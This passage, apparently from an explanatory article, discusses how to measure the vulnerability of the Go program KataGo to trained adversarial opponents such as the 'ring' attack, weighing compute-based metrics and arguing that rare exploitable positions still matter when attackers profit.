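One such measure is exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent does better than it could against perfect play. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent. That opponent averages 0.1 points per round, compared with zero against a player who chooses all three equally often. An upper bound on exploitability would cover every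 opponent, as a disk margin covers every gain and phase change in a disk. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate the best response, and a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the training compute an attacker needs. In simplified form,

C₅₀ = the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins at least half its games.

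The opponent may use no more computation per move than the program it attacks. C₅₀ cannot exceed the program's own training compute, because that much compute is enough to train an equally strong program. If an attacker can copy the program's weights, C₅₀ is zero, since the copy needs no training and wins half the games.

Each successful attack gives an upper limit on C₅₀. An opponent trained for 500 GPU-days (days on a single V100 graphics processor) won more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits against the network repaired nine times. Its training took about 1.8 per cent of the compute spent on that network and the attacks used to train it. A failed attack does not give a lower limit. At 4,096 visits, another opponent won 59 per cent of games, although the first never won more than 4 per cent and a second also failed against deep searches. A tester who had seen only those two failures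 might have called the network robust at that setting. Shi and colleagues faced the same limitation when they searched for pushes that would topple walking robots.

The answer also depends on what counts as the attacker's effort. The opponent trained against the May 2024 network used about 3,700 GPU-days, but about 3,400 of these went into an earlier opponent from which it started. The additional training took about 290 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used for KataGo. For the vision transformer, the 467 per cent in the table falls to about 73 per cent if only new training is counted. A person who has learned the attack from published games needs no training compute.

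The amount of compute an attacker needs is therefore useful for comparing defences against the same attack method and for estimating how hard it is to find an unknown weakness. But it is an unreliable safety margin, because a better attack method or one published example can suddenly reduce it even if the program has not changed.

Tseng and colleagues also measure how much a program's resistance to an attack improves as it searches more. On KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed is estimated to add 150 to 250 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If this held for the four doublings from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, the win rate of a copy of KataGo that stayed at 4,096 would fall from 50 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Doublings probably add less in such deep searches. Even so, the new opponent's win rate against the May 2024 network fell only from 75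 to 56 per cent over the same range, so most of the weakness remained.

A program fails their remaining criterion, which doesn't involve compute, if an ordinarily skilled person could take over at some point in a game and consistently get a much better result. All the networks they defended fail it, because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring.

### When rarity is enough

One objection is that these opponents play Go poorly and win only by creating positions that almost never occur in normal games. KataGo's history partly supports this. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since it appeared in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work.

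KataGo remains extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He started with a two-stone advantage and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that help. By contrast, the expert who used the ring attack in 2022 had given the program nine stones.

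The objection is reasonable when players use KataGo to practise or review their games, because they are not trying to exploit its flaws and a rare mistake does them little harm. They should still distrust its judgement if a large ring of stones appears, since they cannot detect the error from its confidence.

The rarity of a losing position does not protect a program when someone gains by beating it, for example in a prize match or on a public server where the program defends its ranking, because the attacker chooses how often the position occurs. The attacker also does not need to play Go well in general. The opponent trained in 2022 lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.
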